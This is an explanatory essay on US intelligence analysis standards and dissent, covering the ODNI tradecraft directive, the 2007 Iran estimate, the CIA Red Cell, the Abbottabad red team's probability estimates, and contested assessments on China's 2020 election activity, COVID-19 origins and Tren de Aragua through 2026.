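A better version takes a paragraph: "Country X will probably test a long-range missile by 2028. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, which depends mainly on one engineer. He works at the launch site but has no contact with the country's leaders, and he reports that crews are finishing a new pad. We assume the pad is for military use. It could be for satellites, but we think that is unlikely and would reconsider if civilian payloads arrived. Last year we thought a test was unlikely, and we changed our judgment because of the engineer's report."

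An evaluator could not tell from the wording whether the analyst developed the satellite hypothesis at the start and tested the evidence against it or added it just before the deadline.

### How the agencies grade themselves

Each agency must grade a selection of its own papers against the standards and report to the DNI's office every year. The office also reviews papers from all the agencies and sends the agencies its rating criteria. Reviewers rate each paper from poor to excellent on each standard.

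Tim van Gelder, an Australian specialist in reasoning, asked in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019) whether the method is reliable and valid, and whether adding up the scores makes sense. *Better Together*, by Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues, tested reliability the same year. Fifteen trained raters used criteria based on the directive to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another, but group averages were much more consistent, and the researchers recommended at least three raters for each paper. Even consistent scores may not measure good analysis, since raters could agree about how a paper looks but misjudge its reasoning.

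There is little public evidence on whether analysts take alternatives seriously, mainly because the DNI's office does not routinely publish its grades. Richard Immerman, a historian who ran the standards unit and served as ombudsman from 2007 to 2009, wrote afterwards that analysis had improved more than outsiders realised, though he was describing his own programme. John Gentry, a former CIA analyst, was much less impressed when he reviewed the office's record in 2015.

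Analysts can comply with the directive by making only a perfunctory effort. Specialists from government, business and universities at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) said it describes the characteristics analysis should have but not how to conduct it. A serious examination of alternatives would sometimes change the main judgment or lower its probability. Evaluators would need the earlier drafts as well as the finished paper to find out whether this had happened.

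### The 2007 estimate on Iran

The best-known early example of the new practice is the NIE *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. The DNI, Mike McConnell, published its key judgments on 3 December 2007. They came with an explanation of the probability words and confidence levels, and a table comparing the new judgments with those of 2005. In 2005 the agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007 they had high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, and moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007.

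The summary put the disagreements in brackets beside the judgments they concerned. The Energy Department and the NIC had only moderate confidence that the known halt covered the whole programme. INR thought Iran was unlikely to have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb before 2013, while the others gave a range of 2010 to 2015. By contrast, the summary of the Iraq estimate had left out INR's doubts about African uranium.

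The agencies also seem to have seriously considered whether Iran had planted the new evidence, much of which arrived in the summer of 2007, when a draft was nearly ready. Officials told reporters that analysts had spent weeks on this question and decided that it was unlikely. The analysts could still have changed their conclusion at that stage.

The main objection was to the definition of "nuclear weapons program" in a footnote to the first sentence. The definition covered warhead design and secret work on uranium but excluded the enrichment that Iran carried out openly and described as civilian. Iran was still enriching uranium, and making the fissile material is usually the slowest part of building a bomb. Henry Kissinger argued in the *Washington Post* that the footnote changed the meaning of the headline judgment and that most readers would overlook it. In February 2008 McConnell told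 senators that he would have worded the judgments differently, and that design work was perhaps the least significant part of the programme.

Other critics saw the estimate as political. It made a military strike harder to justify, and some conservatives accused officials who had come from the State Department of writing it for that purpose. Bush wrote in his memoirs that it had tied his hands. Later evidence supports the estimate's main judgment, whatever the analysts' motives. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and carried out only some of the work afterwards, and it found no credible sign of any after 2009.

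Kissinger's objection is the stronger one. The estimate labelled its confidence levels and recorded dissents, yet many people came away believing that Iran had stopped working towards a bomb altogether. The revised directive of 2015 addresses this problem in general terms, requiring that readers receive the message the analyst meant to send. It also bars stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as the estimate did when the agencies judged "with moderate confidence" that Iran "probably" would be able to make enough uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015.

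### What is in force in late 2026

Sections 1017, 1019 and 1020 remained in the Act after Congress amended it in December 2025. By May 2025 the DNI's office had made two technical amendments to the 2015 directive, neither of which changed the nine standards. One requires annual training for analysts. The other made the ombudsman an independent official who holds no other post in the office and heads a network of ombudsmen across the agencies. The ombudsman reports to the Deputy Director for Mission Integration, who also directs the grading programme, so the ombudsman may have to investigate complaints about work for which that deputy is responsible.

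The people who carry out these duties have been through two years of cuts. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would reduce the ODNI by more than 40 per cent. She resigned in June 2026, and President Trump, who thought the office too big, made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, its acting head. *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a source defended the first removals by saying those staff had no tasks or outdated ones. On 28 July Pulte announced a fifth round of dismissals, which he said would leave the staff about 30 per cent smaller than it had been weeks earlier. *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that he did not disclose how many people were affected.

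The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as DNI that evening. He wanted to return the office to its traditional work, including coordination among the agencies, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). By November he was asking some former staff to come back, mostly people who had been on loan from other agencies, according to an NBC News report cited in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026).

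It is not publicly clear how many people still grade papers for the DNI, or whether the ombudsman's post is filled. The CIA has its own ombudsman, whose annual survey of analysts is confidential. People familiar with the results told Shane Harris of *The Atlantic*, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026), that many more CIA employees had reported concern about political influence since Trump returned to office. Harris did not know how many had responded to the voluntary survey, so the increase may partly reflect who chose to answer.

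Fewer papers combine the agencies' views since the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the NIC in 2025, amid tension with Gabbard's office, Banco and Landay (2026) reported for Reuters in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*. An intelligence official told them that the CIA had begun to co-write some again in recent months. The rules on alternative views in estimates do not require the NIC to write any particular estimate, and when agencies write separately, policymakers have to find the disagreements themselves.

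## The CIA Red Cell and the red team on the bin Laden compound

George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, created the CIA's Red Cell, a permanent unit for alternative analysis, within two days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress did not require the intelligence agencies to do such analysis until three years later. In 2011, officials assembled a separate red team only to assess whether Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan.

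### How the Red Cell works

William Colby had earlier proposed giving someone the formal job of devil's advocate, after Egypt and Syria surprised both Israel and the American intelligence agencies by attacking in October 1973. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article in the CIA's journal, the agencies discussed the idea but did not set up an office or write a procedure for it.

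Micah Zenko, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in an account excerpted on the blog Isegoria that Tenet called in his chief of staff and Jami Miscik, a senior manager of analysis, around midnight on 12 September. He told them to "tell me things others don't" and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Miscik and two senior analysts started the unit the next morning. In WORLD's *Red Cell insider*, former member Mark Henshaw remembers the order as a call for "the loose cannons and the wild thinkers".

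The CIA's managers chose the first members for creativity and deliberately left out terrorism experts. The group included junior and senior CIA analysts, a case officer (who recruits and runs spies), an analyst from the National Security Agency and one Middle East specialist. Miscik wanted people who could take the existing reporting and "put it back together in different ways". The group tried "what if" scenarios and premortems, in which analysts imagine that a plan has failed and work out why. Other analysts rarely had time for this. The CIA's inspector general later found that, before the attacks, the branch assessing terrorism had produced one piece of alternative analysis.

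Zenko calls the Red Cell "semi-independent". An NIE must be coordinated among agencies, and an ordinary CIA paper gives the agency's view. A Red Cell memo goes out under the unit's own name and commits nobody else to its view, so colleagues who disagree with it have less reason to dispute the wording.

### What the memos look like

The early memos were three pages long and had titles such as "How Usama Might Try to Sink the US Economy". In "The View from Usama's Cave", the analysts guessed at what bin Laden was thinking.

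WikiLeaks published two later Red Cell memos in 2010. One of them, *Afghanistan* (2010), discusses how to keep Western Europeans behind the war. It describes the unit's job as taking an "out-of-the-box" approach and offering another viewpoint on any subject. The Dutch government had just collapsed in a dispute over its troops in Afghanistan. France and Germany had sent more soldiers although 80 per cent of people polled there opposed it. The Red Cell thought their leaders could do so because hardly anyone cared, as at most 1.3 per cent named Afghanistan as their country's most urgent problem. It warned that a summer of heavy casualties might turn this apathy into demands to leave.

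To prevent that, the paper suggested telling the French about Afghan civilians and refugees, and the Germans about terrorism, opium and refugees reaching Germany. It also suggested that Afghan women could appeal to European women, who supported the war less than men did.

The unit interpreted its task loosely in this memo. The memo gives no dates or probabilities, which makes its forecast hard to score, and it does not identify an official judgment that it disputes. Kent's convention left the choice of American action to policymakers, but here the analysts devised it themselves. France did withdraw its combat troops early, in 2012, after an Afghan soldier killed several French soldiers, but Germany kept forces in Afghanistan until 2021. The other leaked memo, from February 2010, explored what might happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

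### Influence and present state

Paul Frandano, who helped run the Red Cell for its first four years, believed that annoying senior analysts was part of the job. Some were annoyed that non-experts were questioning their work, and others later admitted they had envied the unit's freedom. Philip Mudd, who helped lead analysis in the Counterterrorist Center, did not object to the memos but would ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" Carmen Medina, another senior analyst, thought the early unit was too male and too white to understand how people in developing countries saw things.

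There is little public evidence that a Red Cell memo changed a decision. The unit's record on Iraq is discouraging. It had existed for a year when the agencies wrote the October 2002 estimate, yet they used no red team to test the estimate's assumptions. The Red Cell could write about anything, but no rule required the estimators to consult it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching notes for Zenko's 2015 book, *Red Team*, describe the unit as still active. In September 2026, three former intelligence officers drew lessons from it in The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World*. One of them, Robert Ovelmen, was co-chief of the Red Cell after the attacks and won the CIA's highest award for analysis in 2004, which suggests that the agency's leaders valued the work. The CIA discloses little about the Red Cell, and its current size and output are not public.

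### Estimates from 30 to 95 per cent

Analysts followed a man they believed to be bin Laden's former courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, after he told someone by telephone that he was "with the same people as before". In spring 2011 no one had positively identified bin Laden there. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser point out in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014) that the occupant might have been another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

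The question of whether bin Laden was at the compound came up in about 40 intelligence reviews and several meetings with President Obama. No official record of the estimates is public, so the figures come from journalists who interviewed participants. Friedman and Zeckhauser rely mainly on the account of a March meeting in Mark Bowden's book *The Finish*. Bob Woodward's Washington Post report, quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011), adds the estimate by Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center.

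| Source of the estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team hunting him | 95% |
| Most participants | about 80% |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | 60% |
| Michael Leiter | about 40% |
| Lowest figure reported | 30 or 40% |

When someone remarked that Leiter's figure was low, he replied that it was still 38 points better than anything they had had before.

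The public first heard a more confident account. After the raid, an official told reporters that there was "high confidence" that the compound held an important terrorist and a "strong probability" that it was bin Laden (*Official Press Release of the Killing of Osama bin Laden*). The official attributed the second judgment to experts who had worked on the subject for years, and did not mention a red team or any disagreement. The lowest figure in *US Rolled Dice in bin Laden Raid* (Gorman and Entous, 2011), published two days after the raid, was 60 per cent.

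### What the red team was asked

The Associated Press (2011) described the red team that August, drawing on a television documentary that included an interview with Obama. Terrorism experts took a fresh look at the evidence at the last minute and had more doubts than the CIA's team, mainly because they did not believe that bin Laden would risk having so many visitors. Obama still approved the raid. The 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers* dates his approval to 29 April. American special forces killed bin Laden in the house on 1 May, Washington time.

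The red team seems to have had the same evidence as everyone else. Morell told Bowden, "We are all looking at the same things", and attributed the differences to past experience. His involvement in the 2002 assessments of Iraq's weapons had made him wary of partial evidence. The red team could therefore test the reasoning, but it added no facts. Its main objection depended on a guess about how much risk bin Laden would accept. That guess was wrong, as was the agencies' guess in 1962 that Khrushchev would consider putting missiles in Cuba too reckless.

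The accounts disagree about what the red team was told to do. Friedman and Zeckhauser write that it had explicit instructions to interpret the evidence sceptically, and attribute the lowest estimate to it. In a KUNC interview, *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), Friedman called the lowest estimates the least credible. But the Associated Press described the team's work as a fresh look. If the team was told to reach its own conclusion, its estimate might deserve extra weight because its members had not spent years on the search. It is also unclear whether Leiter's 40 per cent and the red team's low figure were separate estimates.

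### How Obama read the numbers

Obama found the discussion frustrating. Bowden quotes him as saying it offered "not more certainty but more confusion". He put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at about fifty-fifty, and later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama could have done better. They ask the reader to imagine two urns of marbles, one 40 per cent red and the other 80 per cent red. A player who cannot tell the urns apart picks one and draws a marble. The chance of drawing red is 60 per cent, the average of the two. Treating it as lower means giving the first urn extra weight for no reason. Similarly, someone who finds several estimates equally credible should act on their average. For 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent, the average is about 69 per cent.

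Obama's figure was well below that, so he had in effect given the low estimates more weight. They suggest two common habits that might explain this. People tend to say fifty-fifty when a question is complicated, and to lower their estimates when they fear disappointment. They consider the second habit a confusion, because the harm a failed raid would do is a reason to demand better odds before ordering it, not a reason to believe the odds are worse.

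The average probability that bin Laden was in the compound depends heavily on how one treats the red team's estimate, which was the lowest. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser think a deliberately sceptical team deserves less weight, and leaving its estimate out raises the average from 69 to 78 per cent. They also note that the team leader who estimated 95 per cent may have been too attached to the case. Most people in the meeting put the probability at about 80 per cent, so counting each person once would give a different average again.

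Averaging estimates also requires everyone to have seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both start with a 5 per cent estimate of the chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 per cent, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40. The average is 35, but the right answer is higher than either estimate because each analyst has a reason for alarm that the other lacks. If the two signs are independent, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives about 84 per cent. Averaging would have been a mistake in Britain in 2002, when the analysts best able to judge a report on Iraqi chemical weapons had not seen it.

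### Likelihood, confidence and waiting

Friedman and Zeckhauser's second criticism is that the participants used one set of numbers for two purposes. A wide spread seemed to show both how likely bin Laden's presence was and how shaky the evidence was. James Clapper, then the DNI, called the figures percentages "of confidence". The DNI's analytic standards require analysts to keep likelihood and confidence separate, but here their leaders combined the two.

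They argue that decision-makers need to know how much the estimate might change if they wait. They call this the estimate's responsiveness, and illustrate it with three invented reports to the president, all of which give the present chance as 70 per cent.

| Intelligence expected in the next month | Where the estimate may stand afterwards | Case for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 70 or 80%, all equally likely | Weakest |
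| Some | 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (a 20% chance) or zero (a 5% chance) | Moderate |
| Possibly decisive | 100% (a 35% chance), zero (a 15% chance) or still 70% (a 50% chance) | Strongest |

The possible later estimates average 70 per cent in every row. If they averaged more, analysts would already expect to raise their figure and should do so now. By April 2011 the agencies had perhaps tried nearly every way of learning more about the compound, and each week increased the chance that bin Laden would notice them. If so, Obama's situation was close to the first row, where uncertainty is a poor reason for delay. They recommend giving a president one combined estimate and one statement of how much new information could change it.

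*The Point Of Probabilities*, published on the economist John Kay's website, disputes the reading that Obama meant the odds were 50 per cent. It argues that he meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and that the probability estimates hid this. That is a fair reading, since none of the estimates came from a record of similar cases.

Obama still had to choose, and any choice implies some view of what chance of success would be good enough. If a failed raid would do half as much harm as a successful one would do good, a raid is worthwhile at any chance above one in three. Every estimate in the table except a 30 would then justify it, and the argument over the right average hardly matters. If failure would do twice as much harm as success would do good, the chance has to exceed two in three. Morell's figure is then too low to justify the raid and the majority's is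 high enough, so the president should find out why they differ. Seeing the spread of estimates helps a president check whether the disagreement affects the decision, which a single average would hide. Since Obama ordered the raid while treating the chance as about even, a figure of 69 would presumably have led to the same decision.

The doubt may have mattered more to the choice between bombing the house and raiding it. Bombing would have put no Americans on the ground, but a raid could establish who was inside and recover documents.

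### Judging the estimates by the outcome

Bin Laden was in the house, but this does not show that 95 per cent was the best estimate. If the evidence supported 60 per cent, he would still have been there in six out of ten such cases. His presence was about 2.4 times as likely on the team leader's figure as on an estimate of 40 per cent, so finding him there is modest evidence for the leader's figure. Judging the leader properly would take a record of many such estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the same point about the decision, arguing that the outcome does not show how careful the process was.

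### A standing unit and a single review

The Red Cell can raise a subject before anyone asks about it, and its members can get better at the work with practice. Its weakness, which Mudd raised in his question, was that readers may not face a decision that the memo bears on. The Abbottabad red team did have a reader who was about to make a decision and wanted an answer, but with days to go the team had little chance to request new intelligence that might test its doubts about the visitors.

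A single review can still be useful if its instructions are clear. In 2007 Israeli officials told the United States that a building in Syria looked like a nuclear reactor. Zenko recounts in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* that Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, gave the data to "dedicated contrarians" and told them to explain why it was not a reactor, why it was not meant for weapons and why North Korea was not involved. Others could then compare this rival explanation with the evidence. A probability from a team with such orders is much harder to use, because nobody can tell how much it reflects the team's real opinion. Asking the Abbottabad team for its best argument against the CIA's case, and then separately for each member's own estimate, would have avoided the problem.

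## Disputed American assessments from 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, American intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether China tried to influence the 2020 presidential election, where COVID-19 came from, and whether Venezuela's government controlled a criminal gang. No single event could settle these questions the way the Abbottabad raid quickly settled officials' earlier, private disagreement. On all three questions, Donald Trump and his senior officials preferred an answer that only a few agencies or analysts supported at the time.

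### China and the 2020 election

A 2018 executive order requires intelligence agencies to report on foreign threats to each federal election. The National Intelligence Council sent its classified report on the 2020 election to Trump, senior officials and congressional leaders on 7 January 2021, two weeks before Trump left office. In March, Avril Haines, the new director of national intelligence, released a version without the sources as *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021).

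The agencies defined election influence as any open or secret effort by a foreign government to directly or indirectly affect an American election, including its candidates and voters' preferences. They defined interference as influence aimed at the technical process of voting, such as registration and counting.

Most agencies judged that China had not interfered in the 2020 election, and that it "considered but did not deploy influence efforts intended to change the outcome". They thought Beijing wanted stable relations with Washington and expected both parties to be hostile. In their assessment, Beijing expected Trump to press harder on trade and Biden to be better at rallying allies, but believed economic pressure and lobbying would work on either. Beijing had also seen how much Russia's meddling in 2016 had damaged Moscow's relations with Washington. Chinese state media did criticise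 Trump's policies, but the majority thought this was meant to improve China's standing.

The National Intelligence Officer for Cyber, the NIC's senior analyst on digital threats, disagreed. He gave more weight to signs that Beijing wanted Trump to lose, and thought it had acted on that preference, especially in the summer of 2020, while keeping its efforts small enough to avoid a backlash. His view appeared in one sentence of the key judgments and in two paragraphs after the discussion of China.

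| | Majority | Officer for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with voting | None found | No information suggesting it |
| Beijing's main aim | To shape American policy on China | To counter anti-China policies |
| Influence on the election | Considered, but not attempted | At least some steps against Trump, mainly through social media and official statements |
| Preferred result | Neither was worth the risk | Trump's defeat |
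| Confidence | High | Moderate |

Part of the dispute was about wording. The officer applied the agencies' own definition of influence, which covers indirect efforts, while the majority denied only efforts "intended to change the outcome" in its headline judgment. Both judgments would be true if a government posted hostile messages about a candidate without expecting to decide the result. But the two sides also read Beijing's motives differently, and the majority thought the state media's criticism was not about the election.

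The NIC had been closer to the officer's position a few months earlier. In August 2020 it wrote that Beijing preferred Trump to lose and had expanded its online influence activity, but was reluctant to run a large covert campaign that might backfire, according to IANS's *US spy agencies split over China election intel* (2026). In the January paper, the majority argued only that neither result was worth the risk of getting caught, and Beijing's preference appeared only in the minority view. The two papers do not contradict each other.

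The majority's high confidence is harder to defend than its conclusion. The National Intelligence Council explained that high confidence generally means few gaps in the intelligence and few assumptions. Several of the majority's reasons concern what Beijing "probably" believed, and the officer who oversaw the assessment rejected its conclusion. The sources are still secret, though, and may be better than the public text suggests.

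### The director's letter and the ombudsman

John Ratcliffe, then the DNI, agreed with the officer for Cyber. He could have had the main text rewritten, as John McCone did in 1963, but instead wrote a letter, which the assessment mentions below its key judgments. In effect, the director had dissented from a paper issued by his own office, which was unusual.

The Washington Examiner's *Minority view in intelligence assessment argues China meddled in 2020* (2021) quotes the letter at length. Ratcliffe wrote that China had sought to influence the election, and that the agencies described similar actions by Russia and China in different terms. He complained that naming only one officer put that officer on "a metaphorical island", when other analysts agreed but stayed quiet under institutional pressure.

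Barry Zulauf, the analytic ombudsman, lent some support in his report to the Senate Intelligence Committee that month. He found that Russia analysts and China analysts used "influence", "interference" and the confidence levels differently, partly because they had different insight into the two countries' leaders. China analysts also seemed reluctant to bring their work forward, because they tended to disagree with the administration's policies and did not want to support them. Two national intelligence officers who wrote an alternative analysis in October 2020 met "considerable organizational counter pressure".

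But Zulauf also blamed the other side. *Everything Trump's Election Speech Did Not Prove*, a Lawfare article by Bower, Curlee and colleagues (2026), quotes the ombudsman's finding of attempted politicization "from above and below". Career analysts thought political appointees were exaggerating the Chinese threat, while the appointees thought analysts were suppressing it. Zulauf's report supports the officer's complaint about inconsistent standards, but it does not show that China did more than the officer claimed.

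### The documents of July 2026

Trump returned to the subject in a televised address on 16 July 2026, during his second term. He alleged that China had interfered in the 2020 election and that the agencies had covered it up, according to Axios' *Trump alleges vast conspiracy to commit and cover up election fraud* (2026). The White House released a large set of documents the same day.

*What Do the Election Security Documents Say About Chinese Interference*, by Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an argument in a 30-page exchange of emails from October 2020. CIA and FBI analysts thought China was collecting information but doing little to influence voters on a large scale. The national intelligence officer for cyber and the National Intelligence Council's director for election threats thought this understated what China had done. After failing to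 agree on wording, the two announced a separate "alternative analysis" rather than go on arguing and "drive you all nuts". They believed Beijing had taken "some low-level, exploratory steps" against Trump, IANS reported.

Harding regards this as ordinary professional disagreement. But unlike most analysts, the two officers worked for the NIC and could issue a memorandum through it without persuading the head of an agency. Brian Jones, the British weapons analyst who objected to the Iraq dossier in 2002, had no such outlet.

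The heads of the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Homeland Security Department and the DNI's office approved a fact sheet (White House, 2026) stating that China and its proxies "bought, stole, or hacked" registration data on as many as 220 million voters, some of it not public. The White House quoted the agencies' definition of interference, which covers activity aimed at voter registration, and took it to include collecting the data.

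The agencies had not applied the definition that way. Their 2021 assessment reported that Russian hackers had taken some voter data from state and local networks, but judged that this was probably unrelated to the election. The agencies still found no sign that any country had tried to alter the voting process. Voter lists are useful to an intelligence service, and the White House was right to quote the agencies' warning that an adversary could alter such data to stop people voting, but none of the released documents shows that China did so.

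Reporters also questioned the number. Frontado (2026), in *Many allegations, little evidence*, traced the nearest figure to a list held by an unidentified Chinese entity. The list included about 204.8 million American voter records from 2016 that seemed to have been leaked or compromised. Several other documents described the data as public or commercially obtained. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims*, found new details about Chinese collection of voter data but nothing that changed the agencies' conclusions about 2020.

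The allegation of a cover-up is also weak because much of the intelligence circulated at the time. Just Security's *An Initial Readout of Trump's Election-Interference Speech* cites a June 2020 item in the President's Daily Brief about Chinese pressure on a White House official, and a July 2020 CIA paper, sent to readers across the government, about Chinese hacking of campaigns. The officer's dissent reached Trump and congressional leaders in January 2021.

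The FBI recalled one report, which alleged that China had sent fake driving licences to America so that its sympathisers could vote for Biden. CSIS notes that the source was a defector repeating a friend's account of a rumour, and that the FBI recalled more than 1,000 reports between 2019 and 2025. Recalling this one until someone could question the source again looks reasonable, though Harding thought the FBI handled it messily.

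The strongest new evidence for the minority view is a CIA summary of reporting from 2018 to 2020. It describes extensive Chinese plans to turn public opinion against the Trump administration, but does not make clear whether China carried them out. Bower and colleagues object that the summary contains no analytic judgments and includes only reports that point in one direction. One of them, Julia Curlee, is a former CIA analyst who lost a post on Trump's National Security Council staff, so she is not a neutral critic, but anyone can check the objection against the document. Just Security found no new coordinated assessment in the release, so the January 2021 judgments remain the agencies' joint view.

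In December 2021 the officer for Cyber was still arguing, in an email that the White House released, that the agencies had described similar Chinese activity inconsistently and that Congress should look into it. IANS noted that Trump, in his July 2026 address, told four bodies, including the FBI and the CIA, to look into how the agencies had handled the reporting on China. Ratcliffe, who sided with the minority in 2021, now runs the CIA.

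### The origins of COVID-19

In May 2021 President Biden gave the agencies 90 days to try to determine where the COVID-19 virus came from. They could not agree. The summary the NIC published in August listed how many agencies held each view and with what confidence, instead of presenting one view as the main text and the others as dissents.

The agencies agreed that the virus was not a weapon, that Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak, and that it had probably infected people in a small initial exposure by November 2019. Most thought, with low confidence, that it was not genetically engineered. The agencies considered two explanations plausible, contact with an infected animal and a laboratory-related accident. The NIC attributed the split mainly to how agencies weighed intelligence reports against scientific papers, and to gaps in both.

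The table shows the positions that the agencies published or that officials and journalists later disclosed.

| | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC and four unnamed agencies | Animal, low confidence | Animal | No change announced |
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory | No change announced |
| Energy Department | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence | No change announced |
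| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | No change announced |

The 2021 summary named only one agency, the NIC. In February 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported the Energy Department's change, and the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, confirmed his agency's view. Congress then voted without opposition to require the DNI to declassify information on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the dispute. The resulting report, in June 2023, named the FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA.

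A list like this shows the split accurately, but it can lead readers to count the agencies on each side. In 2021 five bodies favoured an animal origin with low confidence, and one favoured a laboratory origin with more confidence. By the agencies' own definition, low confidence can mean that the information is fragmentary or its sources questionable. Several low-confidence judgments are therefore not much stronger than one, especially since the agencies were reading much the same evidence, as the officials who disagreed about Abbottabad were.

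The 2023 report added that the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory accident "for different reasons". Two separate arguments for the same conclusion can strengthen it, but not if each agency doubts the other's argument. In 2002 the CIA and the Energy Department agreed about Iraq's nuclear programme but disagreed about the aluminium tubes. The published COVID-19 report did not give the two agencies' reasons, so readers could not tell whether each accepted the other's argument.

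The CIA announced its change on 25 January 2025, two days after the Senate confirmed Ratcliffe as its director. The timing looked political because Ratcliffe had argued publicly for years that the virus came from a laboratory. Officials told reporters that the review had begun under Biden and that the previous director, William Burns, had told analysts to take a position. Ratcliffe made the decision to publish. Officials also said the analysts had reached their position without significant new intelligence, and the CIA stated that both explanations were still plausible, so readers learned little about the virus from the change.

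Listing a single position for each agency also conceals disagreements inside it. In September 2023 House Republicans disclosed a CIA officer's allegation that six of the seven analysts on the agency's COVID-19 team had favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence, and that managers had rewarded them for changing their minds. The CIA denied paying analysts to reach particular conclusions. In December 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that three scientists at the Defense Intelligence Agency's medical intelligence centre had concluded that a laboratory had manipulated the virus, but that the 2021 review did not include their analysis.

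In April 2025 the White House put up a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin of the pandemic, a more definite position than any agency has published. Bower and colleagues found the same gap between claims and documents in material on the virus that Tulsi Gabbard released as DNI.

### Venezuela and Tren de Aragua

Tren de Aragua is a Venezuelan criminal gang that also operates in the United States. On 15 March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, an eighteenth-century law for removing citizens of a hostile country during a war or invasion, to deport people accused of belonging to the gang. He justified this by claiming that the gang acted at the direction of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. NPR's *U.S. intelligence memo says Venezuelan government does not control Tren de Aragua* reported that the government quickly deported about 137 alleged members to a detention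 centre in El Salvador without due process.

The agencies had already examined the claim. Stephen Miller, a White House deputy chief of staff, asked for a joint assessment in late January, and the NIC delivered one in late February, according to CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request*, also by Harding. The assessment concluded that the government did not control the gang. The *New York Times* reported the conclusion on 20 March, and the Justice Department opened a leak investigation the next day.

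Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, asked the NIC on 24 March to "rethink" its assessment by the end of the week. He wrote in an email that sending gang members into the United States was the act of a hostile nation, even if the Venezuelan government "isn't specifically tasking or enabling" the gang's operations. He was arguing about what counts as a hostile act, which is a matter for lawyers and policymakers. The analysts had instead assessed whether the government directed the gang, and Kent's email gave no evidence that it did.

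On 3 April Kent wrote that the text needed some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS". CSIS sets out a more innocent explanation, that officials wanted analysts to consider recent interviews with detained migrants. Asking analysts to revisit an old judgment is normal, but the FBI, which relied most on such interviews, dated the reporting behind its view to February 2024, more than a year earlier. The explanation also does not fit Kent's stated aim of protecting Gabbard and the president. Gabbard's office called the *Times* report about the emails "false and fabricated".

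The NIC finished its new version on 7 April and kept its main judgment. The analysts wrote that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its movement to the United States. Their reasons included Venezuelan police operations against the gang, its loose structure, and the money and coordination that directing it would have required. They acknowledged that some officials might work with it for profit. As the directive on analytic standards requires, they also described what would change their minds, such as signs of weapons transfers.

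FBI analysts agreed with the overall assessment but dissented on one point. They believed that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies in the United States and four South American countries to destabilise those countries' governments. Most other agencies did not find the underlying reports credible. The detainees had reasons to tell American officials what they wanted to hear, and half a page of the memorandum explains how analysts had weighed such sources. Harding thinks agencies tend to overrate intelligence they collect themselves, and the FBI was closer to these interviews than the other agencies were.

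The FBI's view was more useful to the administration than the majority's, but it fell short of the president's claim. The FBI held that "some" officials had helped the gang, but it agreed with the judgment that the government was not directing it.

The memorandum became public in early May, after the Freedom of the Press Foundation obtained it through a records request. About a week later Gabbard dismissed Mike Collins, the NIC's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (Klepper, 2025) reported that each had more than 25 years' experience. Gabbard's office told Klepper, without giving examples, that the two had opposed Trump and that she was working to "end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, responded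 that without evidence, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

Gabbard's office accused the two dismissed career officials of political bias a week after a judgment that undercut the president's policy became public. Harding found the accusation "extremely difficult to believe". New administrations often replace senior officials, and Collins was only acting in the post, but Gabbard's office did not present the dismissals as a routine change.

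### When leaders take a side

In 2002, when President Bush's administration wanted to stress the threat from Iraq, officials cut the agencies' dissents from the public paper. In July 2026 the White House instead published the dissenters' emails and attacked the analysts who had disagreed with them.

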